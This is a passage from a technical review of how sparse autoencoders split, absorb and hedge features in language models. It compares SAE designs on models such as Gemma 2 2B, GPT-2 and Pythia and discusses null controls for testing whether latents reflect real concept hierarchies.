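The most detailed example is a curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the model decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 percent of their variance. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten cover the curve with overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. For most counts, about two of the ten are active. Replacing the activation's position in the six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

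But the causal role of such a curve may vary. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later reported that removing the subspace of a helix fitted to character counts had little effect on line breaking at ordinary widths, but increased errors at larger ones.

The character counts are also evidence against endless, arbitrary cutting. Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the first latent, which fixes the others. A circle has no such starting point. They did find some splitting, but it followed a second variable, line width. Of three latents that fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one fires for all line widths, another fires more on wide lines and the third fires more near the end of the line. These latents combine position and width rather than covering shorter stretches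 of the curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined more concepts, including colour, temperature, age and dates. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with widths of 32,768 and 65,536 and, for the designs that set L0 directly, target values of 64, 128 and 256. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They report that the latents often outnumber these dimensions about tenfold.

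Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways to represent a manifold. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace and fires together. In "shattering", each latent covers its own region and excludes the others. In "dilution", several redundant latents cover each region. The Llama SAEs mostly show dilution, so many latents on one concept need not mean many subconcepts, even at a fixed width.

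The latents for years show a different pattern. Most of the SAEs have some latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. The year 1987 would then belong both with other years in the 1980s and with other years ending in 7. Neither group contains the other, so these latents form neither a tree nor a simple chain.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

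If a continuous feature splits because each latent has only one direction, giving each unit several directions should help. The Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi does this by dividing the dictionary into groups of directions. It works like a TopK SAE, but keeps the $s$ groups with the largest total response instead of individual latents. The sparsity limit counts groups, so all directions within a kept group can be active, and a group of two directions can represent every point on a circle. An added penalty shrinks unneeded directions within a group.

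This reduced fragmentation but did not leave one unit per concept. Among the units selected for their response to month names in Mistral 7B, the dominant contributions came from 12 ordinary latents, compared with two SASA groups, one of which contained the full circle of months in calendar order. On GPT-2 small, the researchers compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions. The table compares SASA with the best result among the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on each measure.

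| Measure on GPT-2 small | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Correct prediction of the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preserved next-token performance | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

These gains do not show that the concepts were continuous, because a subspace dictionary can also reduce splitting when concepts are hierarchical. The ten families include countries and animals as well as weekdays and months, and a group with six directions could represent "dog" and several breeds as easily as an arc of a circle. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons and places them in separate regions, much as a small taxonomy would. The family test also compares a whole SASA group with single latents, which makes it easier for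 SASA to keep a concept in one unit.

### Overlaps and moving boundaries

The pattern of overlap between latents is more informative. In the circle with two active latents, each latent shares half of its inputs with the neighbour on one side, half with the neighbour on the other, and none with the rest. These overlaps link the latents into a ring, or into a chain if the curve has ends. In a tree, a child shares all of its inputs with its parent, while siblings that are true alternatives share none. Bayesian models that compare trees with rings and chains can use this difference.

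Tests for overlap between latents have to use firing patterns, because similarity between decoder directions is an unreliable guide. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Measures based on which latents fire together recovered the groups best, while decoder similarity failed. A very sparse dictionary can also hide the chain of overlapping latents along a continuous feature. If only one latent fires at each point on a curve, neighbouring latents never fire together, just like latents for different dog breeds.

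A second sign is that the boundaries move when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start. A boundary between dogs and cats should return in every run, whereas a cut at 3:00 on a continuous circle might move to 4:00. In a related result, Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly across SAE designs, but the positions they jointly encoded along a given manifold agreed closely. Poor matching alone is weak evidence because retraining changes many latents for other reasons. The cuts should also slide along the curve while the curve itself stays the same. Stable cuts do not rule out a curve, as the character counts show.

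Defenders of the hierarchical view can reply that a real tree may vary continuously at its leaves. Bhalla and colleagues' list of manifolds includes geography, which they describe as a hierarchical tree, although they sampled it with continuous coordinates. A model could represent France as part of Europe and also represent position within France. A wide dictionary might then divide France differently in every run while the boundary between France and Spain stayed fixed. If the boundaries between the narrowest latents moved between runs, that would count against a hierarchy only at that level, and the levels above would have to be tested separately.

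## Does splitting appear where no hierarchy exists?

Splitting can appear in data with no hierarchy. The clearest case is the test on two featureless clusters mentioned earlier, and toy studies with independent features add others. It is harder to say how often this happens, because most available controls measured how readable or useful the latents were, not how they split.

### Two clusters with no subgroups

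Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated points in 100 dimensions from an equal mixture of two Gaussian clusters:

$$x = s\mu + n, \qquad s = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100})$$

The vector $\mu$ has length 2, which is enough to sort more than 95 percent of the points into the right cluster. The noise $n$ has the same distribution in every direction, so neither cluster has subgroups.

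The obvious dictionary has two latents, with decoder vectors along $\mu$ and $-\mu$. SAEs with two latents learned roughly this solution when the weight $\lambda$ of the L1 penalty was between 1 and 3. At lower weights both latents often fired on almost every point, and at higher weights they often fired on none. To find the lowest loss this dictionary could reach, the researchers fixed its directions and searched over its encoder scale and firing threshold, using 100,000 points. They compared losses for weights up to about 7, above which the best two-latent dictionary fires on fewer than 2 percent of the points.

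The researchers compared the best two-latent dictionary with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. To build the larger one, they drew 1,000 random points from the mixture, shrank them by a factor $\beta$ to make the encoder vectors, and rescaled them to unit length to make the decoder vectors. All latents had the same threshold, and only $\beta$ varied with $\lambda$. The larger dictionary had a lower combined loss (reconstruction error plus penalty) over the whole range of weights. Overfitting cannot explain the result, because the construction does not depend on a training set. The researchers also trained wide SAEs on the mixture, and these too used many latents at every weight.

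This happens because most of the variation in these data is noise. The average squared length of a point is 104, and only 5 of that lies along $\mu$, so even a perfect two-latent dictionary leaves 95 percent of it unexplained. The larger dictionary can lower its loss by reconstructing some of the noise.

Whether this counts as splitting depends on the matching rule. A typical random latent has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the direction of its own cluster, so it would count as novel under a rule based on decoder vectors. Its firing pattern is more like a child latent's. A rough calculation suggests that, at the largest $\beta$ in the search, a latent fires on about 3 percent of the points in its own cluster and 0.4 percent of those in the other. The experiment shows that many narrow latents can outperform two broad ones where no subtypes exist, but few researchers would mistake these latents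 for a hierarchy of concepts.

Makelov and colleagues built the toy model to explain a result from GPT-2 small, which was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One property the model uses is whether the correct next name, here Mary, appeared first or second. In one attention head, SAEs trained on such sentences often split this two-valued property into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small, mostly separate subset of the sentences with the same name order, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in the subsets.

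The model's own representation of name order seems much simpler. The researchers averaged the activations for each order and swapped one average for the other. In more than 80 percent of cases, the model then gave the same answer as when they inserted activations from a sentence with the other order.

The fragments were also more similar across random starts and across training sets than expected by chance. Stable boundaries are therefore weaker evidence of real subtypes than they might seem, because something in the activations can make the same split recur even when the split is meaningless.

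### Combinations of independent features

Unlike the narrow latents in the two-cluster test, latents that combine independent features have sensible names. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this kind of combination feature composition and give the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle". They distinguish it from splitting, though the two can look alike when the true features are unknown.

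Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs learn such combinations. Their data had two sets of two features, and each input contained one feature from each set. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with one set on each axis, and the researchers trained SAEs on this compressed representation. They tried three versions of the data. The table compares the average L1 penalty of two four-latent dictionaries, one with a latent for each feature and the other with a latent for each pair, assuming exact reconstruction and feature strengths between 0 and 1.

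| Data | Penalty, single features | Penalty, pairs | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | mostly pairs |
| Both features, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | almost always pairs |
| One feature alone on 75% of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 | a mixture of both |

The result in the first version may not be an error. A commenter on the study pointed out that equal strengths place every data point on a diagonal between the axes, so the pairs are arguably the true features of these data, and Anders agreed. A related objection applies to the second version, because little in the activations distinguishes the original axes from other directions.

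The third version avoids this problem because inputs with a single feature lie on the axes. Single-feature latents also have the lower penalty in this version, yet the SAEs did not reliably find them. Since the objective favours these latents, the failure must come from the optimisation. Such a small network may be unusually prone to this failure. The researchers also did not widen the dictionary to see whether single-feature latents were replaced by latents for pairs of features. The study therefore shows that SAEs learn combinations of independent features, but not that they split this way as they grow.

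There is some evidence of composition in real models. Bussmann and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first and found that many latents broke down into more basic parts. But in a hierarchy, a labrador latent would also break down into "dog" and whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs, so this result fits a hierarchy as well as independent features.

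### A tree that can be drawn in either order

Crossed properties, such as colour and shape, can look exactly like a tree, but "red triangle" fits as well under "triangle" as under "red". This suggests checking whether a whole set of latents fits only one order of splitting, as a real tree does, or two equally well, as a crossed design does. For example, three kinds of animal with three breeds each form a tree if each breed's vector is the sum of a direction for its kind and a direction of its own. The nine combinations of three colours and three shapes form a crossed design if each combination's vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. If all these directions are at right angles to one another and equally strong, the nine narrow latents in each case have the following properties.

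| | Three kinds, three breeds each | Three colours, three shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Other latents at a cosine of 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cosine between two such neighbours | always 0.5 | 0.5 or 0 |
| Equally good groupings into threes | 1 | 2 |

The second row reflects that a breed's siblings are also siblings of each other. By contrast, a red triangle is close to a red square and to a blue triangle, but the square and the blue triangle share neither color nor shape.

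The same asymmetry can be measured in bits. If all nine cases are equally common, then

$$H(\text{kind} \mid \text{breed}) = 0, \qquad H(\text{breed} \mid \text{kind}) = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the first property once the second is known. Knowing the breed determines the kind, but knowing the kind still leaves three possible breeds. For colour and shape, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits in both directions, so neither property belongs above the other in a hierarchy.

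Comparing decoder vectors alone can make a crossed design look like a hierarchy if one property is stronger. If the colour component is twice as long as the shape component, latents that share a colour have a cosine of 0.8 and those that share a shape have only 0.2, so a clustering method would put colour on top. Firing patterns avoid this problem because "red" and "triangle" both fire on every red triangle, whatever their relative strength. The check therefore has to look for a second valid grouping even when the first looks convincing.

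It would have helped in several of the cases described earlier. For example, the latent for digits in base64 strings could sit under "base64" or "digits". However, a model could have a genuine hierarchy of animal species and also a property that cuts across it, since many species divide into male and female.

### Transformers with random weights

Another kind of control keeps the text and the dictionary training but removes what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case throughout the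 model and in the other everywhere except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on example texts, and the researchers tested how well the explanation identified the tokens on which the latent fired. In the larger models, trained and randomised versions scored similarly. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh random vectors. Readable latents therefore require some consistent structure in the input, but little or no learning in the model.

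Latents in the randomised models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas later layers of trained models had latents that fired on more tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

Heap and colleagues did not measure splitting. A latent for a single token has no kinds to divide into, but it could still split by context, so it is hard to guess how much splitting a random model would show. A random transformer may also contain some hierarchy. The version with trained embeddings is an especially doubtful null control because vectors learned from word co-occurrence can already have a hierarchical layout, as Nava and Wyart showed. Even with random embeddings, attention mixes information from neighbouring words, which could carry topical structure from the text into the activations. These models are therefore better for showing what training adds than what happens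 without a hierarchy.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap in small transformers that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The input never states the board position, so the model has to work it out. For each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, the study took the F1 score of the latent that identified it best, then averaged these scores across properties. It also tested how well the whole board could be reconstructed from latents that rarely gave false positives.

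| Game and measure | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, average F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, average F1 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.08 |

These scores measure how well the dictionary recovers known properties, and again do not measure splitting. The contrast with Pythia still suggests that a control is most informative for concepts that are not explicit in the tokens. The chess properties would also suit the check for crossed designs, since "knight on f3" belongs equally under "knight" and "f3".

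### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Another test leaves the model unchanged and restricts the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the decoder or the encoder vectors frozen at random values. In a third version, called soft-frozen, each decoder vector could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The table gives results for SAEs with a width of 73,728 and an L0 of 160 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

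| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic explanations were about as accurate for the soft-frozen latents (0.88) as for the fully trained ones (0.90). Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Sensible names for latents are therefore weaker evidence of hierarchy, because a dictionary that learned very little can still produce readable latents.

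However, across two models and several layers, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In an earlier test on the name task, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen decoders were much worse for editing than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs.

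The soft-frozen version also had more freedom than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, which is above the 0.4 threshold that Leask and colleagues used to match latents on Gemma. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

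None of these experiments measured splitting, since each model had dictionaries of only one width. Even with several widths, a fully frozen decoder could not serve as a control for splitting measured by comparing decoder vectors. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B are nearly at right angles to each other, so a latent in a wide dictionary would almost never point close to one in a narrow dictionary. The comparison would have to use firing patterns instead.

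### From a possibility to a rate

All of these results are compatible with the hierarchical view. A control shows that splitting can arise without a hierarchy, but not that it arose that way in a particular trained model. The same training procedure could split noise in one dataset and follow a real taxonomy in another. Splitting also doesn't always occur without a hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary of four latents on four independent features, it recovered all four.

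The reply is correct, but it leaves the Bayes factor unknown. Suppose 60 percent of broad latents split in models known to have a hierarchy. If 55 percent also split in the null control, one split has a Bayes factor of about 1.1 and is almost no evidence of hierarchy. If only 5 percent do, the factor is 12. The null control gives the splitting rate without a hierarchy, but the rate with one has to come from data with a known hierarchy, such as synthetic benchmarks. The evidence would then come from a trained model splitting much more than its control, rather than from splitting alone.

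The way latents split could be more informative than the amount of splitting. There are 280 ways to sort nine narrow latents into three groups of three, so a random grouping would have a 1 in 280 chance of matching a taxonomy that a researcher wrote down in advance. A match would be strong evidence against arbitrary cutting. It would be much weaker evidence against crossed features, because a crossed design has two natural groupings and the researcher could easily have written down one of them. Ruling out both explanations requires one control with random structure and another with crossed properties.

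The SAEs for the model and its controls would also need the same widths and a suitable L0, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found mixing when L0 was too low. Part of this work may need no new training, because Heap and colleagues have already trained SAEs on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model at four widths, from 16 to 128 times the size of the activation vector. Matching latents across those widths, in the trained and randomised versions of the model, would give a first estimate of how much splitting the model's training adds.

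## Do parent latents survive beside their children?

If a model holds concepts in a hierarchy, it should represent the general concept as well as its more specific versions. But Dorrell's theorem implies that a wide dictionary can lose the parent latent even if the model has the general feature. To tell whether a parent latent is missing because the model lacks the feature, researchers need a general concept that they can detect in the model without the dictionary.

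### The missing letter S

Chanin and colleagues studied the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. To find where the model stores the letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction per letter in the activations. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, for the latents whose encoder vectors were closest to those directions. For each letter, only one or two latents stood out.

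But none of the dictionaries matched the probe. Letter latents in the sparser dictionaries were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in the denser dictionaries missed fewer words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

The "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" comes from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its F1 score is 0.81, so it looks like a fairly good detector. The latent for "short" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

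To see whether the model relies on this contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. When they first removed the probe's direction from its decoder vector, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using a general S feature, and only the latent for that feature had a gap. The dictionary had attached the S direction to the latent for one word.

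In this case, a missing parent latent is not evidence against a hierarchy. But the hierarchy is modest, since "short" belongs with other words that start with S only because of its spelling. Most published absorption rates come from this same spelling task, so they may not apply to concepts such as dogs and labradors.

### Width at a fixed sparsity

Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption if the probe identifies the letter, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent clearly has the largest effect when zeroed. That latent must also point at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. This measure is conservative because it excludes parents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the parent's role. The researchers still found absorption in every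 SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for other models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

In *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to partial and shared absorption. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Differences between the designs were clearer at larger widths. Bussmann and colleagues used the benchmark to compare the same three widths on Gemma, averaging over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. Most designs often got worse as they grew, but the Matryoshka SAE improved or held steady on almost every measure.

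Peng and colleagues found that parents were easiest to detect in their widest dictionaries, which seems to conflict with these results, but they also let more latents fire as width increased. Sparsity appears to matter a great deal too. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 at an L0 of 40. Jin and colleagues report 0.19 for the same design, layer, width and text collection at an L0 of 100. The number of latents per letter also falls, from three at the lower L0 to 1.15 at the higher one. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different training settings, but it suggests that many missing parents reappear when more latents can fire.

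In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent that fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. That was in a dictionary of 300 latents. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", which have latents of their own. The general latent survives, but it no longer satisfies activation implication.

### Stitching dictionaries together

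Leask and colleagues used stitching experiments to show what happens to the rest of a dictionary as it grows. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, adding the novel latents and using the others to replace the most similar latents already there.

To decide which latents replace which, they link latents across the two dictionaries when their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above the threshold, then swap each connected group as a block. They moved from 768 latents to 12,288 this way, in four doublings. At each doubling, adding the novel latents raised L0, and swapping the linked groups lowered it on average. Both steps tended to improve reconstruction.

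The fall in L0 fits the view that the training objective produces splitting, because the larger dictionary describes similar information with fewer active latents. Most of its latents are used for this, since Bussmann and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found only about a third of the latents to be novel when a dictionary doubles in size.

Some of the linked groups contain one old latent and two more specific successors, as in ordinary splitting. In others, one new latent is close to several old ones, which fits a combination of concepts such as "blue square" better than a tree. Counting the groups that contain both a close copy of the old general latent and its specific successors would directly measure how often parents survive, although a copy could still have gaps in its firing.

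### Parts and kinds

Even if a general latent disappears, its direction may remain inside the specific latents. Leask and colleagues looked for such shared directions with meta-SAEs, which rebuild each decoder vector from a few meta-latents. A latent for Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many meta-latents resemble latents in smaller SAEs, which is roughly what absorption predicts.

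But a list of parts is not a hierarchy of kinds, because the parts need not be categories that include the whole. Einstein was a scientist, but Germany is a country, not a category he belongs to. Chanin and colleagues mention a version of this example in which one part is "starts with E", which is a fact about his name.

The parts also don't form a tree, because "scientist" and "connected with Germany" overlap without either containing the other. Einstein belongs to both, but Marie Curie belongs only to the first and Berlin only to the second. Researchers could check a whole meta-SAE this way by comparing the sets of latents that use each pair of meta-latents. If the parts formed a tree, almost all pairs of sets would be nested or separate. But the check could miss a real tree, because a meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse and might merge "animal" into "dog" as an ordinary SAE does.

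Bussmann and colleagues measured how much of a dictionary such parts can explain. Their meta-SAEs had a quarter as many latents as the dictionary under study and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder vector. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, they explained 55 percent of the variance in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE (which limits the number of active latents per batch) and 42 percent in a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka figure is lower possibly because that SAE has more latents for general concepts, so its specific latents don't have to include those concepts' directions. The ordinary SAE's latents are still more than sums of a few common parts, since 45 percent of their variance was unexplained.

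### Nested dictionaries

If sparsity pressure removes parent latents for concepts the model really represents, reducing or counteracting that pressure should bring them back. Several dictionary designs do this in different ways, so researchers can use them to test this explanation as well as to improve dictionaries.

A Matryoshka SAE requires the first part of its dictionary to work without the rest. If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the main loss is

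$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2$$

In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, $\mathcal{M}$ contains the dictionary sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions, so training favours using them for information that is useful on many inputs, while later latents can specialise.

The dog and labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first level contains only the dog latent, and the second adds the labrador latent. On a labrador input, the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. If the dog latent fires, the first level reconstructs $f_1$ and has a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the dog latent does not fire, so the first level reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. The full dictionary still reconstructs the input perfectly, but the first level's larger error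 raises the training loss.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter instead of three. It explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, a small drop, as expected if splitting and absorption had been helping reconstruction. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent for female words without the gaps, alongside latents for Lily and Sue.

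The effect depends on how strongly training enforces the nesting. Absorption got worse when Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller levels less weight in the loss, and when they used three levels instead of five. It got slightly better with ten. These results are consistent with nesting protecting real parents, but also with it pushing some latents to be general regardless of what the model contains.

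### Feature hedging

Nested dictionaries rely on a narrow level learning parents without mixing in their children. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the first-letter study, tests this in the simplest case, an SAE with a single latent trained on data with one parent, two children and one unrelated feature. The latent learned a mixture of the parent and both children rather than the parent alone, and left out the unrelated feature.

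Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing "hedging" and attribute it to the reconstruction error. A latent that represents two correlated features has a lower average error if it points partly towards both. In one of their simulations with a single latent, a parent feature occurs on 25 percent of inputs, and its child occurs on a fifth of those. The latent's cosine similarity with the child is about a quarter of its similarity with the parent. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a dog latent in a narrow dictionary should tilt towards "labrador".

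Hedging and absorption are nearly opposites. Absorption requires a hierarchy, while hedging requires only a correlation. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries become wider, and hedging as they become narrower. Absorption puts a negative amount of the child into the parent's encoder vector, while hedging puts a positive amount into both the encoder and the decoder. When features tend not to occur together, hedging mixes them with a negative sign, as too low an L0 also does.

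To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then measured how far the old decoder vectors had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions and with a copy of the SAE trained for just as long without new latents. Old latents that had been hedging should lose part of the new features. On Gemma 2 2B, this happened much more at widths of 4,096 and below, but it still occurred at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for stylesheet links in web pages mostly took its direction from an older latent for "rel", the HTML attribute that marks these and several other kinds of links.

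Hedging complicates the Matryoshka results because the inner levels are themselves narrow SAEs. It could even create false parents. Suppose two features are correlated but each sometimes occurs without the other. If an inner latent for the first feature has mixed in some of the second, it may fire weakly whenever the second occurs. A later latent for the second feature would then appear to be a child of the inner latent, and activation implication would hold, although neither feature implies the other. A strong L1 penalty can prevent this mistake, as it did in one of the simulations with correlated features, but such a penalty also encourages absorption.

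One compromise is to give the inner levels less weight, so that the two effects partly cancel. In the hedging study's simulation of one parent and three equally common children, the dictionary was almost perfect when the inner level had a quarter of the outer level's weight. When the children differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them. The parent latent still contained some of the most common child and was slightly absorbed into the rarest. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each level at about 0.75 times the next larger one gave better probing and splitting results than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, while absorption stayed low. The parent that a Matryoshka SAE learns therefore depends partly on these weights.

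### Encoding one latent at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary SAE computes all its latent activations at once. The paper's matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) picks the dictionary direction that best matches the model's activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. If the dog direction is picked first, the remainder of a labrador input contains only what distinguishes labradors from other dogs, and the next step can pick a direction for that difference.

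The paper compares SAE designs on a synthetic tree with 11 top-level concepts, three of which have three children each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings directions that pointed away from each other, although the true directions did not. The MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, except when siblings were very similar, where it kept the levels apart but recovered the siblings less accurately.

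Hedging may explain what went wrong in the Matryoshka SAE. Suppose that its parent latent has mixed in a share $c$ of each of three children, so that its vector is $f_1 + c(f_2 + f_3 + f_4)$. When the first child is present and the parent latent fires at 1, the part still to be reconstructed is

$$(f_1 + f_2) - \big(f_1 + c(f_2 + f_3 + f_4)\big) = (1-c)f_2 - c f_3 - c f_4$$

The latent for this child therefore has to cancel its siblings' directions. With $c = 0.2$ and the same pattern for each child, two sibling latents have a cosine similarity of $-0.39$ even if the true features are at right angles.

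The MP-SAE's success is hard to interpret because encoding in sequence can still produce absorption. If the dictionary contains a combined direction for "dog" and "labrador", that direction best matches a labrador input, and the encoder needs only one step for both features. It can then use the step it saved to encode something else, just as in a TopK SAE. Training found a better solution on the synthetic data, but it may not do so in general. The design also assumes that parent and child directions are at right angles, which was true of the synthetic tree.

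The main tests on real networks used image models and models that combine images with text. They did not measure first-letter absorption, but one result is still relevant to splitting. When trained on images and captions together, ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for the two, while the MP-SAE had many more latents that responded to both. A concept that covers both pictures and descriptions of the same thing is more general than one that covers only pictures or only descriptions, so it may be another kind of parent that ordinary dictionaries lose.

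### Penalties on overlap

Two other designs discourage latents from pointing in similar directions. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes cosine similarity between decoder vectors. A labrador latent that has fully absorbed "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dog latent. Moving the shared direction back into the dog latent removes the overlap and avoids the penalty.

C²R, the design of Jin and colleagues, also looks at how the latents fire across a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder vector and adds a penalty proportional to

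$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, or zero if it is negative, and $Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ over the batch. The length of this list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it behaves differently from an L1 penalty.

Suppose a batch of 100 inputs contains 5 labradors and 15 dogs of other breeds. Without absorption, the dog latent fires at 1 on all 20 dogs, and the labrador latent fires at 1 on the 5 labradors. With full absorption, the dog latent fires only on the 15 other dogs, and the labrador latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on the 5 labradors.

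| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Total L1 penalty | 25 | 22.1 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Squared cosine of the decoder vectors | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of lengths times squared cosine | 0 | 3.5 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, and the C²R penalty discourages it. In this example, penalising the lengths alone would favour partial absorption, because they are smallest at a $\delta$ of about 0.37. Multiplying by the squared cosine corrects this, since the product is zero only when there is no overlap.

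Jin and colleagues compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages over five training runs. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its nearest neighbour's. The last column shows how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Similarity | Predictions preserved |
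|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |

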